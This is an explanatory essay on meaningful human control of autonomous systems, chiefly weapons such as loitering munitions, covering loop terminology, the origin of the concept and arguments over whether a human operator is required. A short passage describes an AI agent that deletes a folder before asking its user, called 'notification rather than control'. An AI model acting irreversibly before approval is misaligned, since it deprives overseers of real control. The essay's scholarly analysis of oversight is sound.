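# Must a Human Be at the Controls? Direct Operation and Meaningful Human Control of AI Systems

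## The question and the terms it turns on

Human control of AI systems, a topic in ethics, law and engineering, concerns how people can stay in charge of machines that act without waiting for instructions. Examples include weapons that pick their own targets, cars that brake and steer themselves, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps instead of returning a single answer. Part of the debate is about who must exercise control, and when. Some hold that a person must be at the controls while the machine runs. Others hold that the people who designed the machine, set its limits or sent it out can control it well enough from a distance.

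Two military cases show the difference. The first is the Reaper, an armed drone that British crews fly remotely. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, cites the UK government's 2012 statement to Parliament that the Reaper "is not an autonomous system" and that every use of its weapons depends on commands from the flight crew. In the second case, which is hypothetical, a commander releases a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until its sensors find something that fits a programmed description. (Israel's Harpy NG can search for enemy radars in this way for up to nine hours.) She chooses the area, the time and the type of target. An hour later the munition, which she has no means of calling back, dives on a truck she has never seen. Does she control the weapon?

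Armies already own simpler weapons that raise the question. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes artillery shells whose sensors search for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The shell strikes the first object that matches, which could be a tractor or a school bus. The commander sets the search area shortly before launch and knows its size and location, and the shell has only a short time to search. She therefore has a good deal of control over the area, but she cannot choose which object the shell hits within it.

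### Three strands of direct operation

A direct operational relationship exists when a person receives information from a system while it runs and can act on that information by command, approval, veto or shutdown. The Reaper's pilot has this relationship, but the commander does not once the munition has been launched. The relationship has three elements that usually occur together: the person acts while the system runs (timing), what the person does affects the output (causation), and the person is the system's operator rather than its designer, commander or owner (role).

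Automatic emergency braking shows that a person can operate a system without affecting what it does at a given moment. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, which classifies the ways people take part in running AI systems, that the car brakes too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment. The driver is still the operator at that instant, but has no time to act and no effect on what the brakes do. Adjusting the brakes' sensitivity beforehand did have an effect, though it was not part of the event itself, and the same driver may have done it months earlier.

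A person can monitor a system while it runs without causing its output. For example, someone may watch a dashboard, see nothing wrong and not intervene. If the output needed her approval before it took effect, she made a difference, even if giving approval was routine. If it did not, then on Baum and Laux's analysis her monitoring had no effect on that output. They add that her monitoring still matters because she would have stopped a faulty output. That is true only if she would have noticed the fault and been able to act on it, and monitoring a dashboard guarantees neither.

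A user must also be able to intervene in time to affect the particular act, not just at some point in the session. An AI agent may delete a folder and only then ask its user, who is still at the keyboard, whether that was right. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), on the progress and limits of such agents, describes asking after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". The same paper observes that a user who approves a high-level plan, such as "tidy the archive", cannot catch an error in its low-level details, such as a wrong file name in step nine.

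Role varies independently of timing and causation. The legal scholar Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, separates the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders a particular attack and the individual who carries out the order, and says that each may exercise a different kind of control. All of them affect what happens, but only the individual at the weapon operates it. A superior who watches a drone's video feed and can call off the strike also has timing and causation, but is still not the operator. In office software, an agent that asks its user for approval makes that person both user and overseer, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes, so the user also has to catch the agent's mistakes.

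The human-factors researcher Thomas Sheridan described an older form of this shift: as automation grows, the operator of a process becomes its supervisor. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) take up his list of the supervisor's five jobs in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Only monitoring and intervening happen while the machine runs. Their example is a research-group leader whose AI agent sorts and answers her mail, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she is an operator again and saves little work. If she sets the agent's rules in the morning and reads its log at night, she has causation without timing, like the commander.

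### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and soldiers usually describe such arrangements by a person's place relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Wood (2026), writing mainly about weapons, follows the military usage. A human is in the loop when she takes a direct part in the system's decisions, as the Reaper's pilot does. She is on the loop when the system acts without needing her input but she can override it at any time. A system is off the loop when no human can guide or override it after deployment, as with the commander's munition.

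A human in the loop is easy to confuse with a human on the loop, since either may be looking at a proposed action and a button. Baum and Laux distinguish them by what happens if the person does nothing. A human in the loop is a "gate", and no output takes effect unless she acts. A human on the loop is a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise goes ahead. Baum and Laux find that this distinction also separates levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, though the scale doesn't mark it. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives her a limited time to veto and then proceeds. On the scale this is just one more increment of machine authority, but it means that the machine now acts if she does nothing.

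The terms are less settled when nobody is watching the system. Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop oversight by when the overseer acts. A synchronous overseer can intervene before an output takes effect. An asynchronous overseer reviews logs every day or week and changes how the system behaves afterwards. An anticipatory overseer sets limits before the system operates and can revise them in light of how it behaves. Under this scheme, a person who sets a weapon's limits and adjusts them between missions could count as on the loop, although Wood would call the weapon off-the-loop. This difference need not reflect a disagreement about facts, because Wood's terms concern the power to override a system during a deployment, while an anticipatory overseer shapes the process that produces many decisions but cannot intervene in any single one.

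### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, coined "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in response to two British government statements on drone policy, and called for such control over each individual attack. A month earlier, a minister had promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and had said that such an attack could be entirely legal.

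Article 36 objected that a promise of human control alone excludes nothing, because some human always sets a few parameters of the mission. Its paper called that alone "clearly not sufficient". Ministers cited the same fact as a reassurance. In a Commons debate of June 2013, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), the government's speaker granted that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode but said that a person was always involved in setting its parameters.

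Article 36 then brought the phrase to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, in a memo to delegates in November 2013 and a paper for the expert meeting of May 2014. In the paper, Article 36 (2014) argued that existing practice already assumes human control over when, where and how people use weapons. Crootof dates the phrase's influence from this paper. The phrase was popular with states, but so vague that states could sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Crootof imagines State X, which reads it as informed human approval of each action, State Y, which reads it as a power of veto, and State Z, which regards the original programming as enough control. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted that the words "over individual attacks" were also being dropped, which left it unclear whether people were to control attacks, whole weapon systems or only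 certain functions.

Heather Roff, who worked on the concept with Moyes from 2014, says in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that meaningful human control was always a matter of processes and rules, never of direct physical control, and that talk of a loop does not help. She also recalls that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" meant to get states to negotiate. Her account of the later work is first-hand. But the April 2013 paper did ask that a human operator start each attack by a positive action, so people who took the concept to require an operator had a basis for doing so.

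UN negotiators have since moved to the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while the phrase "meaningful human control" has spread beyond weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical theory of the concept and began to apply it to self-driving cars. Wood finds the phrase in writing on medicine, vehicles and AI in general. TU Delft, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worked, applies the concept in *What is meaningful human control?* to a hiring algorithm that misjudges an applicant and to taxi prices that rise sharply while people flee a terrorist attack.

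### What control is for

People want control over machines for different purposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find three objections behind the demand for human control in war. Robots may do more wrong than soldiers would, because they may be unable to tell combatants from civilians or judge how much force is proportionate. Letting any machine, however good, make life-and-death decisions may be wrong in principle. And it may be hard to hold anyone responsible when something goes wrong. The corresponding purposes are to prevent harm, respect the people affected and keep someone responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, turn these purposes into roles for the human, who must act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, secure the legal conditions for responsibility, and ensure that only moral agents make decisions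 affecting people's lives, bodies and property. *Filling the Empty Box*, a reflection from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), uses such functions to distinguish meaningful control from perfunctory control.

An arrangement that serves one purpose may fail another. If the aim is to prevent harm, the best arrangement is the one that causes the least harm, and sometimes that is a machine nobody can interrupt. A car's emergency brakes, for example, should engage without waiting for the driver. Crootof similarly thinks that requiring timely human approval of every action in cyber defence would be a dangerous impediment. If the aim is respect, a low error rate is not enough, because the rejected job applicant wants a person to consider her case. Responsibility depends on whether someone knew enough and had a real chance to do otherwise, which may be true of a commander with an afternoon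 to plan but not of an operator with two seconds to veto. So the commander might have enough control over her munition for one purpose but not for another.

A responsibility gap arises when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Suppose the munition hits a school bus. Its programmers built it to specification, the commander had no reason to expect a bus there, and the munition itself cannot be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who trace the idea to Andreas Matthias among others, stress that the conditions vary with the kind of responsibility. Some forms of liability require little more than a causal link between a person and the damage, while criminal responsibility normally requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The victims' families might therefore receive compensation even if nobody is to blame.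 In their view, simply appointing a culprit would be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

### Is an operator necessary, or enough?

The claim that an operator is sufficient for control differs from the claim that one is necessary, and hardly anyone defends the first. Article 36 gave the standard counterexample in 2013, a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. He is the operator, he acts in time, and no shot is fired without him, so he has all three strands but very little control. Crootof calls such a person a human rubber stamp and a likely scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that someone in the loop may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. They also say that even a substantial causal contribution may not be enough if the person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or misjudges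 what the system can do. Kozlovski (2025) writes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the literature has converged on the view that "mere" human control is insufficient.

The dispute is over whether meaningful human control requires an operator. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda thinks NATO's targeting procedures can preserve control over autonomous weapons through proper planning and choice of means. Findings about poor supervision, such as bored supervisors approving everything, would show that an operator is not enough for control, but not whether control is possible without one. Refuting the claim that an operator is necessary requires a case of adequate control without one, and the commander's munition is a candidate. A flaw in one scheme for control at a distance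 counts against that scheme but does not establish that an operator must be present.

### The positions

The direct requirement is the view that adequate oversight needs a direct operational relationship. On this view, the commander does not adequately control her munition. Its supporters disagree about whether the operator must approve each act or only be able to stop it. A relaxed account is any view on which a system can be under adequate human control without that relationship. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the system responds to the relevant human reasons and whether its conduct can be traced to a person who understands it. Wood holds that the limits people set on a weapon's use before releasing it can themselves amount to control. Baum and colleagues want people to set the terms for AI agents in advance, inspect the results, revise the terms, and intervene live in the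 cases those terms specify. Roff places control in the rules and institutions through which people manage the conduct of war. Amoroso and Tamburrini let the form of control vary with the weapon and its use, provided that humans remain the fail-safe, the bearers of responsibility and the moral decision-makers.

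## The case for requiring a human at the controls

The direct requirement took shape in the debate over autonomous weapons, where its supporters usually state it as a rule about attacks. For each attack, a person must look at the situation and make a decision without which the attack would not go ahead, though no one has to steer every missile. Supporters disagree about how close to impact that decision must come and how much a single attack may include.

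### Control over individual attacks

In 2013, Article 36 demanded control over "individual attacks" and set out three minimum elements of that control. First, the operator and planners need to know about the target area, why an object has come up as a target, the purpose of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects in that area. Second, an operator must start the attack by a positive act. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. An operator who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on performs the positive act but lacks the information.

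Article 36 (2016) explained its use of the legal term "attack" in a background paper for UN delegates. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires people to make judgements about individual attacks. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must verify that the target is a military objective, weigh the expected advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and call the attack off in certain circumstances. Article 36 infers that a machine may not go from one attack to the next until a human has made a new legal judgement and can act on it. It argues that programming the judgement into the machine beforehand would not be enough, however well the machine performed, because the law requires people to judge case by case.

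Article 36 is less strict about what happens once an attack has begun. It says that if a system operates for a long time, some capacity to stop it "may be necessary", so for a weapon that searches only briefly, an informed decision to activate it could be enough. Its later statements also leave room for some autonomous weapons. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) describes an autonomous weapon as one in which sensor processing, after the human decision, determines the exact object, time and place of the strike. Yet Article 36 (2024) proposed an outright ban only on systems that target people, and a mixture of prohibitions and positive obligations to secure control over the use of force. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it told delegates that "meaningful human control" was a shorthand that more specific rules must give substance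 to.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, takes a harder line. It argues that humans should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", and that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this. Article 36 gives the best reason for distrusting control at the level of operations. A commander could find a large operation acceptable on its broad expected results even though it included actions that would be unlawful on their own. For example, a week's campaign against an armoured brigade might be expected to cause few civilian deaths for a large military gain, but a commander could not use that estimate to decide whether to hit a particular tank parked beside a clinic.

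Human Rights Watch also finds precedents in older law. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off but permits mines that a soldier detonates by command, which fits the direct requirement well. A 1907 Hague convention allowed unanchored contact mines at sea only if they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. Because this rule allowed up to an hour without control, it supports a time limit fixed in advance at least as well as it supports requiring an operator.

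### A decision close in time

The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell sets the strictest rule about timing, arguing in *Banning Autonomous Killing* that a human must make the ultimate decision to kill at or very near the time of the lethal impact. She reasons that the law permits killing only where it is necessary, and that necessity depends on the circumstances. A soldier with a legal right to kill still has to make a moral judgement, and in rare cases conscience may require someone to act against the law.

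She thinks it quite possible that computers will learn to do what experienced battlefield lawyers do, much as they learned to beat people at chess, so her case does not depend on machines being bad at law. But conscience, common sense and intuition seem to her impossible to program. She adds that even a computer that replicated conscience should not make the decision, because nobody could hold it accountable.

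Two other lawyers, Schmitt and Thurnher, argue that no new rule is needed because people will always build and program the weapons. O'Connell answers that programming a computer to kill months or years before an operation is not meaningful involvement in the killing. This is persuasive for gaps of months or years, but the commander in the previous section released her munition an hour before it struck. O'Connell's "very near" would probably exclude the commander, though the example of a programmer working years earlier does not show why an hour is too long. *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, a later article by O'Connell, again defends a ban on legal and moral principle.

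The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar position from a duty not to delegate. In *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making*, as summarised by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, he argues that individuals, armies and states must not give a machine the authority or ability to start using lethal force independently. In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, he argues that the legal principles of distinction (attack only military targets), proportionality (avoid excessive harm to civilians) and military necessity already implicitly require human judgement. Kahn (2022) calls this view "Prohibitionism". The duty not to delegate requires a human to decide shortly before force is used only if the judgements the law calls for concern facts that may soon change.

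### What changes before impact

That last point is the basis of an argument from changing facts:

1. An attack is permissible only if the target is a military objective and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, in the circumstances at the time.
2. Those circumstances can change until the weapon strikes.
3. Applying the law and morality to the circumstances is a human task, which a machine cannot take over.
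4. So a human must know the circumstances, and be able to act on them, until the last practicable moment.

This argument supports only the timing strand of direct operation, not the causation or role strands. It requires a person who can stop an attack, but that person need not approve it first or be the operator. A superior who watches the video feed and can call off the strike would meet this requirement.

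The strength of the second premise depends on where the mission takes place and how long it lasts. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how an enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital while a Harpy circles overhead. But Article 36 accepts that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area on land. A weapon may meet fewer surprises in an hour over open water than in a minute over a market. There is little reason to keep someone watching where little can change, and a person may be unable to use what she sees if everything happens within seconds. The argument is strongest for weapons that loiter over inhabited places, so it counts against the commander's munition.

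The roboticist Ronald Arkin challenged the third premise by suggesting that suitably programmed weapons might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they feel neither fear nor anger. He also acknowledged "daunting problems" in achieving this. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a machine could match or beat soldiers on average and still make disastrous mistakes that a human would have avoided. They cite image-recognition systems that took school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Researchers found these errors by searching for ways to fool the systems, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The reply still holds, because a human check is worth having if the person and the machine tend to make different mistakes, even if the person makes more of them overall.

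### Answering for a particular death

A second line of reasoning looks at what happens after a wrongful killing:

1. Some individual must be able to answer for a wrongful killing, including in a criminal court.
2. She can answer for it only if she chose it, or knew of it and could have prevented it.
3. When a weapon selects its target after release, nobody chose that target or knew of it in time.
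4. So an individual must decide on each target.

Human Rights Watch argues that a commander would escape direct liability because the weapon operated independently of her. It argues that she would also usually avoid command responsibility, which is superiors' liability for their subordinates' actions, because she could neither prevent nor punish the weapon's actions. This reasoning supports a causation requirement, under which someone's decision must determine whether a particular strike happens. It supports a timing requirement only to the extent that the commander's knowledge goes out of date. The person who decides need not be the operator, because a commander who approves a target from headquarters can also be held responsible for the strike.

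Critics reject the second premise. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the philosopher Susanne Burri, who argues that commanders should release autonomous weapons only where they can tell that the conditions for permissible killing hold, and that a commander who released one elsewhere would be responsible for the damage. Johannes Himmelreich defines control in a way that fits this view. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not. A commander could meet this test without operating the weapon after launch.

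Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the commander can know she meets it only if she is confident that the battlefield matches her mental picture in every relevant respect. She cannot have that confidence in cluttered surroundings, where soldiers and machines react to one another. Their argument is good for those surroundings, but leaves open that a commander might be held responsible for a distant strike somewhere more predictable. Human Rights Watch itself notes that, if the law required meaningful human control, a court could convict a commander merely for using a weapon without it. She would then be held responsible for a choice she made before launch.

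### Deliberation about the person

The argument from dignity concerns what people owe to those they kill, including enemy soldiers they may lawfully kill:

1. Anyone who takes a person's life must acknowledge its value by deliberating about that person.
2. A machine cannot do this.
3. Someone who releases a weapon against whatever fits a description has not deliberated about the people it goes on to kill.
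4. So a human must deliberate about each person before the weapon kills him.

Human Rights Watch supports the second premise by saying that machines cannot comprehend the value of a life or the significance of its loss. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt in part, holds that even in war we must acknowledge the personhood of the people we interact with. He says that when an autonomous weapon attacks, in some fundamental sense no one decides whether the target should live or die. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, applied the idea to policing. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quotes him describing force delivered by unmanned systems as an "affront to human dignity".

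This argument requires a strong form of causation, in which the weapon attacks only if a human has decided that it should. The power to veto an attack is not enough, because a supervisor who holds a veto and does nothing has not deliberated about anyone. When the human deliberates matters much less. Suppose a commander spends a week considering whether to kill a particular general and then releases a weapon that can recognise only him. She has deliberated about him, and if nothing relevant changes in the meantime, dignity gives no further reason for her to watch the weapon.

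Burri thinks a robot that attacks an enemy combatant shows no disrespect, just as a lion shows none to its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate and ignores the value of the target's life. Amanda Sharkey (2018) raises a harder objection to the dignity argument. She points out that other weapons also compromise human dignity and that the concept is ambiguous. An artillery crew that shells a trench at night doesn't deliberate about any of the people in it, so the first premise, taken literally, condemns much of ordinary warfare along with autonomous weapons.

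Sharkey advises combining dignity with other objections to autonomous weapons, while *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* is subtitled "Put Human Dignity First". Supporters could accept that shelling a trench is wrong for the same reason. Or they could ask for less, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do in requiring that life-and-death decisions trace back to human intentions. The artillery crew meets that weaker condition, but then the commander with her munition may meet it too.

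### Roles for the human, and levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for the human from these concerns: fail-safe actor, accountability attractor (someone involved closely enough for a court to establish their knowledge or intent) and moral agency enactor. The human must fill all three roles in every use of force, but some weapons and uses require more human control than others to make this possible.

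The two authors therefore reject any single formula. The Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which places human control at the planning stage, may work for targets that planners have already mapped, but it helps little with targets that appear during a mission. A rule against all autonomy would forbid missile defences that hardly anyone objects to.

Amoroso and Tamburrini grade the alternatives on a slightly modified version of a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. They set out its five levels in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, and the right-hand column gives the limits they proposed in their 2021 article.

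| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects targets and starts any attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | Everywhere |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a human must approve the attack | By agreed exception, for planned attacks on known targets, or in places such as deserts and high seas where there are no civilians |
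| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort | By agreed exception, for purely defensive systems that fire at objects |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets under goals that humans set beforehand | Nowhere, unless time and space are so confined that the choice of target is reliably a human's |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. States could agree exceptions through "if-then" rules about the mission, its targets, where the weapon operates and how it works. For example, a rule might require only a supervisor with the power to override the system if it defends only against objects and operates in a sufficiently orderly setting. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming count in favour of levels 1 and 2. The commander's munition loiters and operates at level 5, so it does not meet this standard. The form of control can vary under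 this scheme, but almost every permitted use still has a person who can stop the attack, which keeps the scheme close to the direct requirement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a salvo of British Brimstone missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves, because a human has chosen that line of tanks. They exclude, as a borderline case, a Brimstone that searches a "kill box" for anything matching its target profile, even though its operator must be convinced that valid targets are there. They report that an early Brimstone, which had only this autonomous mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force then had the missile modified so that a person could select the target by laser. Evidently, in at least one campaign, a military user found it necessary for a human to choose the target.

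At levels 2 and 3, a human decides on a machine's proposals, and Elke Schwarz's work raises doubt about how well people can do this. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Schwarz and Neil Renic argue that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets. Two familiar features of systematic killing compound the effect. These are authorisation, in which someone higher up sanctions the killing, and routinisation, in which killing becomes a procedure. Together they erode moral constraint. Schwarz and Renic are arguing against those who defend such weapons as potentially more humane.

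The argument also applies to control at a distance, because a commander who has released many munitions may come to set their limits with less care. But an operator who approves a machine's proposals all day faces the same pressures, and people also tend to trust automated advice too much. The argument therefore supports better deliberation more clearly than it supports direct operation. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to protect that deliberation by designing systems that give operators information they can understand and explain why a target is proposed, and by training operators to know where the system is likely to fail.

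### A ban in disguise?

Wood objects that the direct requirement is really a ban on autonomous weapons, presented as a condition on their use. If every weapon must be under meaningful human control, and such control means direct control over each individual attack, then no weapon that selects its targets off the loop can qualify. The history of the debate gives this objection some support. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* records that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots apparently moved from calling for a ban to calling for meaningful human control. It adds that the strictest readings of the phrase draw on arguments that supporters of a ban had made earlier. The charge of disguising a ban is unfair to Human Rights Watch, though, which explicitly asks for one, and Wood acknowledges that the groups he criticises also campaign openly for a ban.

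The objection is more damaging when Wood turns to weapons that few people want to ban. The American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS shoot down incoming missiles or shells, and active protection systems do something similar for vehicles. Wood says that such defences often need no human in or on the loop, and that navies and armies have used some autonomous systems for decades. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat these three as supervised systems whose operators can intervene. If they are right, these defences would break a rule requiring a human to approve each shot, but not one requiring only that a human be able to stop it. With seconds to impact, however, operators may not have time to intervene.

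One reply is to accept the ban and all its consequences. Human Rights Watch's position in 2016 comes closest to this, although its memorandum does not discuss missile defences. This keeps the principle simple, but a ship's crew would have to forgo a defence that might save their lives because no person could approve each shot in time. That is hard to justify if one purpose of control is to prevent harm. Roff, in her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, makes a related complaint about preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate system merely because a human fired the mortar.

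Another reply exempts defensive systems that fire at objects. O'Connell limits her rule to offensive force, and Amoroso and Tamburrini allow level 4 for purely defensive systems of this kind. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) calls for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and regulates others. The exemption fits the dignity argument well, since nobody needs to deliberate about an incoming shell. It fits the argument from changing facts less well, because an airliner on a radar screen is also an object, as is a radar station with a crew inside. Where the exemption also removes the need for a veto, its supporters have to explain why the system is still under control. The natural answer is that people know beforehand what the system will meet and do, which is how relaxed accounts justify control at a distance.

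The remaining reply is to count more strikes as part of one attack. Wood warns that if every strike counts as an attack, the requirement would also cover older weapons that scatter several warheads over an area. He adds that the legal term can cover a larger concerted effort, citing the Red Cross commentary on the Geneva protocols. Article 36 had already accepted in 2013 that one attack may include several target objects, so this does not refute its position. On this reading, an officer who switches on a ship's defences against a salvo of missiles could start a single attack by a single positive act.

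The word "attack" could be interpreted so broadly that the requirement would have no effect. Article 36 itself warns that autonomous weapons may expand the word's meaning from the tactical level towards whole operations. Commanders would then assess larger areas and longer periods at once, and would judge the particular risks to civilians less accurately. Nine hours of searching over a province could count as one attack, with no human decision required after launch. To prevent this, supporters have to limit what counts as one attack. A briefing from the Geneva Academy recommends limiting the area and duration of every attack, so that people can recognise changed circumstances and adjust in time. A short search of an empty valley for one type of tank might then count as one attack, even if nobody could recall the weapon during the search. Searching the next valley would require a new human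 decision.

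## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

The main relaxed account of control grew out of a long-standing philosophical question about what control people must have over their own actions to be responsible for them. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended one answer to actions that people carry out through autonomous systems. They proposed two conditions, neither of which refers to an operator. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for it.

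### Guidance control

Theories of free will differ over what responsibility requires, which affects what people can hand over to a machine. Libertarian theories hold that people are responsible because they have a special power to act independently of prior causes. If so, handing a decision to a machine might seem to end human responsibility for it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that this idea often supports the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. They prefer compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if prior causes explain what they do. Hobbes and Hume's older version required only that an action come from the person's own desires and not from outside force. That is too lenient, because we don't hold people responsible for acting on desires produced by a serious mental disorder.

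More recent compatibilists look for a capacity for rational control. Fischer and Ravizza, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, start from a rough formula: a person has guidance control of an action if it issues from her own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism. Their finished theory asks for a "moderately" responsive mechanism. By "mechanism" they mean little more than the way in which the person comes to act, as Fischer (2010) explains in *Precis of My Way*. To test the mechanism, one holds it fixed and asks what she would do if she had good reason to act differently. (She need not actually be able to act differently, which would be what Fischer calls regulative control.)

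Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out what moderate responsiveness involves:

- **Regular receptivity.** In a range of possible situations where there is sufficient reason to act otherwise, the person recognises that reason. The pattern of what she does and doesn't recognise must make sense, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
- **Weak reactivity.** In at least one such situation, she also acts otherwise for that reason.

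Their example is someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If she would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, she is receptive to at least one reason. But if she would not have seen $6 million as too much, her pattern of judgments is baffling, and she fails the test of regular receptivity. Reactivity matters because recognising a reason is no use to someone who cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go into the street to help someone, but whose phobia makes this extremely difficult.

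Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control requires ownership as well as responsiveness to reasons. If a hypnotist gave someone a way of deciding that responded to reasons very well, her actions would still not be her own. A person acquires ownership by taking responsibility for the mechanism behind her decisions. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of those effects, and she must base both beliefs on her evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this sense, because she knows that she chose a random method and so cannot blame the coin for the result.

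### From one mind to people and machines

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head. To widen the idea, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended-mind thesis, which holds that a mind can include things outside the skull, such as a notebook someone relies on instead of memory. If a mechanism for deciding can include a notebook, it can also include a targeting system, its interface and the crew that uses it. We can then ask whether the whole arrangement responds to reasons and whether anyone has taken responsibility for it, as Fischer and Ravizza asked about a person.

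The two authors claim only that if autonomous systems are part of the mechanisms through which people act, guidance control can supply the conditions for controlling them. They do little to show that autonomous systems are part of those mechanisms. The extended-mind thesis would be hard to apply to the commander's munition, since she cannot consult it, correct it or find out what it is doing after launch. But the account can rely on a weaker claim. A ship's crew makes decisions through a process involving many people and instruments, and we can ask whether that process responds to reasons without supposing that the ship has a mind.

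When one person acts alone, that person notices the relevant fact, decides what to do about it and answers for the result. When the account is extended to a self-driving car, however, a sensor may detect the fact, a programmer may have decided the response years earlier, and the owner may have to answer for the result. The account therefore needs one condition for how well the whole arrangement responds and another for the person who answers for it.

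### Tracking

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge. In a version of the problem that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use, a viewer sees Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final against Nadal, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. Federer has won, but rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which he also won. The viewer's belief is true and well-grounded, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. For Nozick, someone knows a proposition P only if P is true, she believes P, she would not believe P if P were false, and she would believe P if P were true.

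Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the last two requirements to machines. Suppose that a commander uses a method, M, to find out whether there are children at a target. M tracks the presence of children if both of these statements are true:

1. If there were no children at the target and the commander used M, M would not indicate that there were.
2. If there were children at the target and the commander used M, M would indicate that there were.

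These are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen in circumstances that may not be the actual ones. The difference from an ordinary "if" matters when, for example, a detector is stuck and always reports an empty street. On a day when the street is empty, its report is correct, and the ordinary conditional "if there are children, it reports them" is true in the logician's sense, simply because there are no children. The subjunctive version is false, because the detector would still have reported an empty street if children had been there.

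The system must respond to the commander's reasons as well as detect children. The authors imagine that the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom she may in principle attack. Her reasons have changed, so the system's behaviour should change too. But her reasons changed because the facts did, which makes it hard to tell whether the system is tracking the facts or her reasons. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies, distinguishes the two as "world-tracking" and "reason-tracking". The difference would be clearer if a commander decided that nobody may fire near a school, although nothing had changed on the ground. A weapon with perfect sensors that was still following yesterday's instructions would then track the world but not her reasons.

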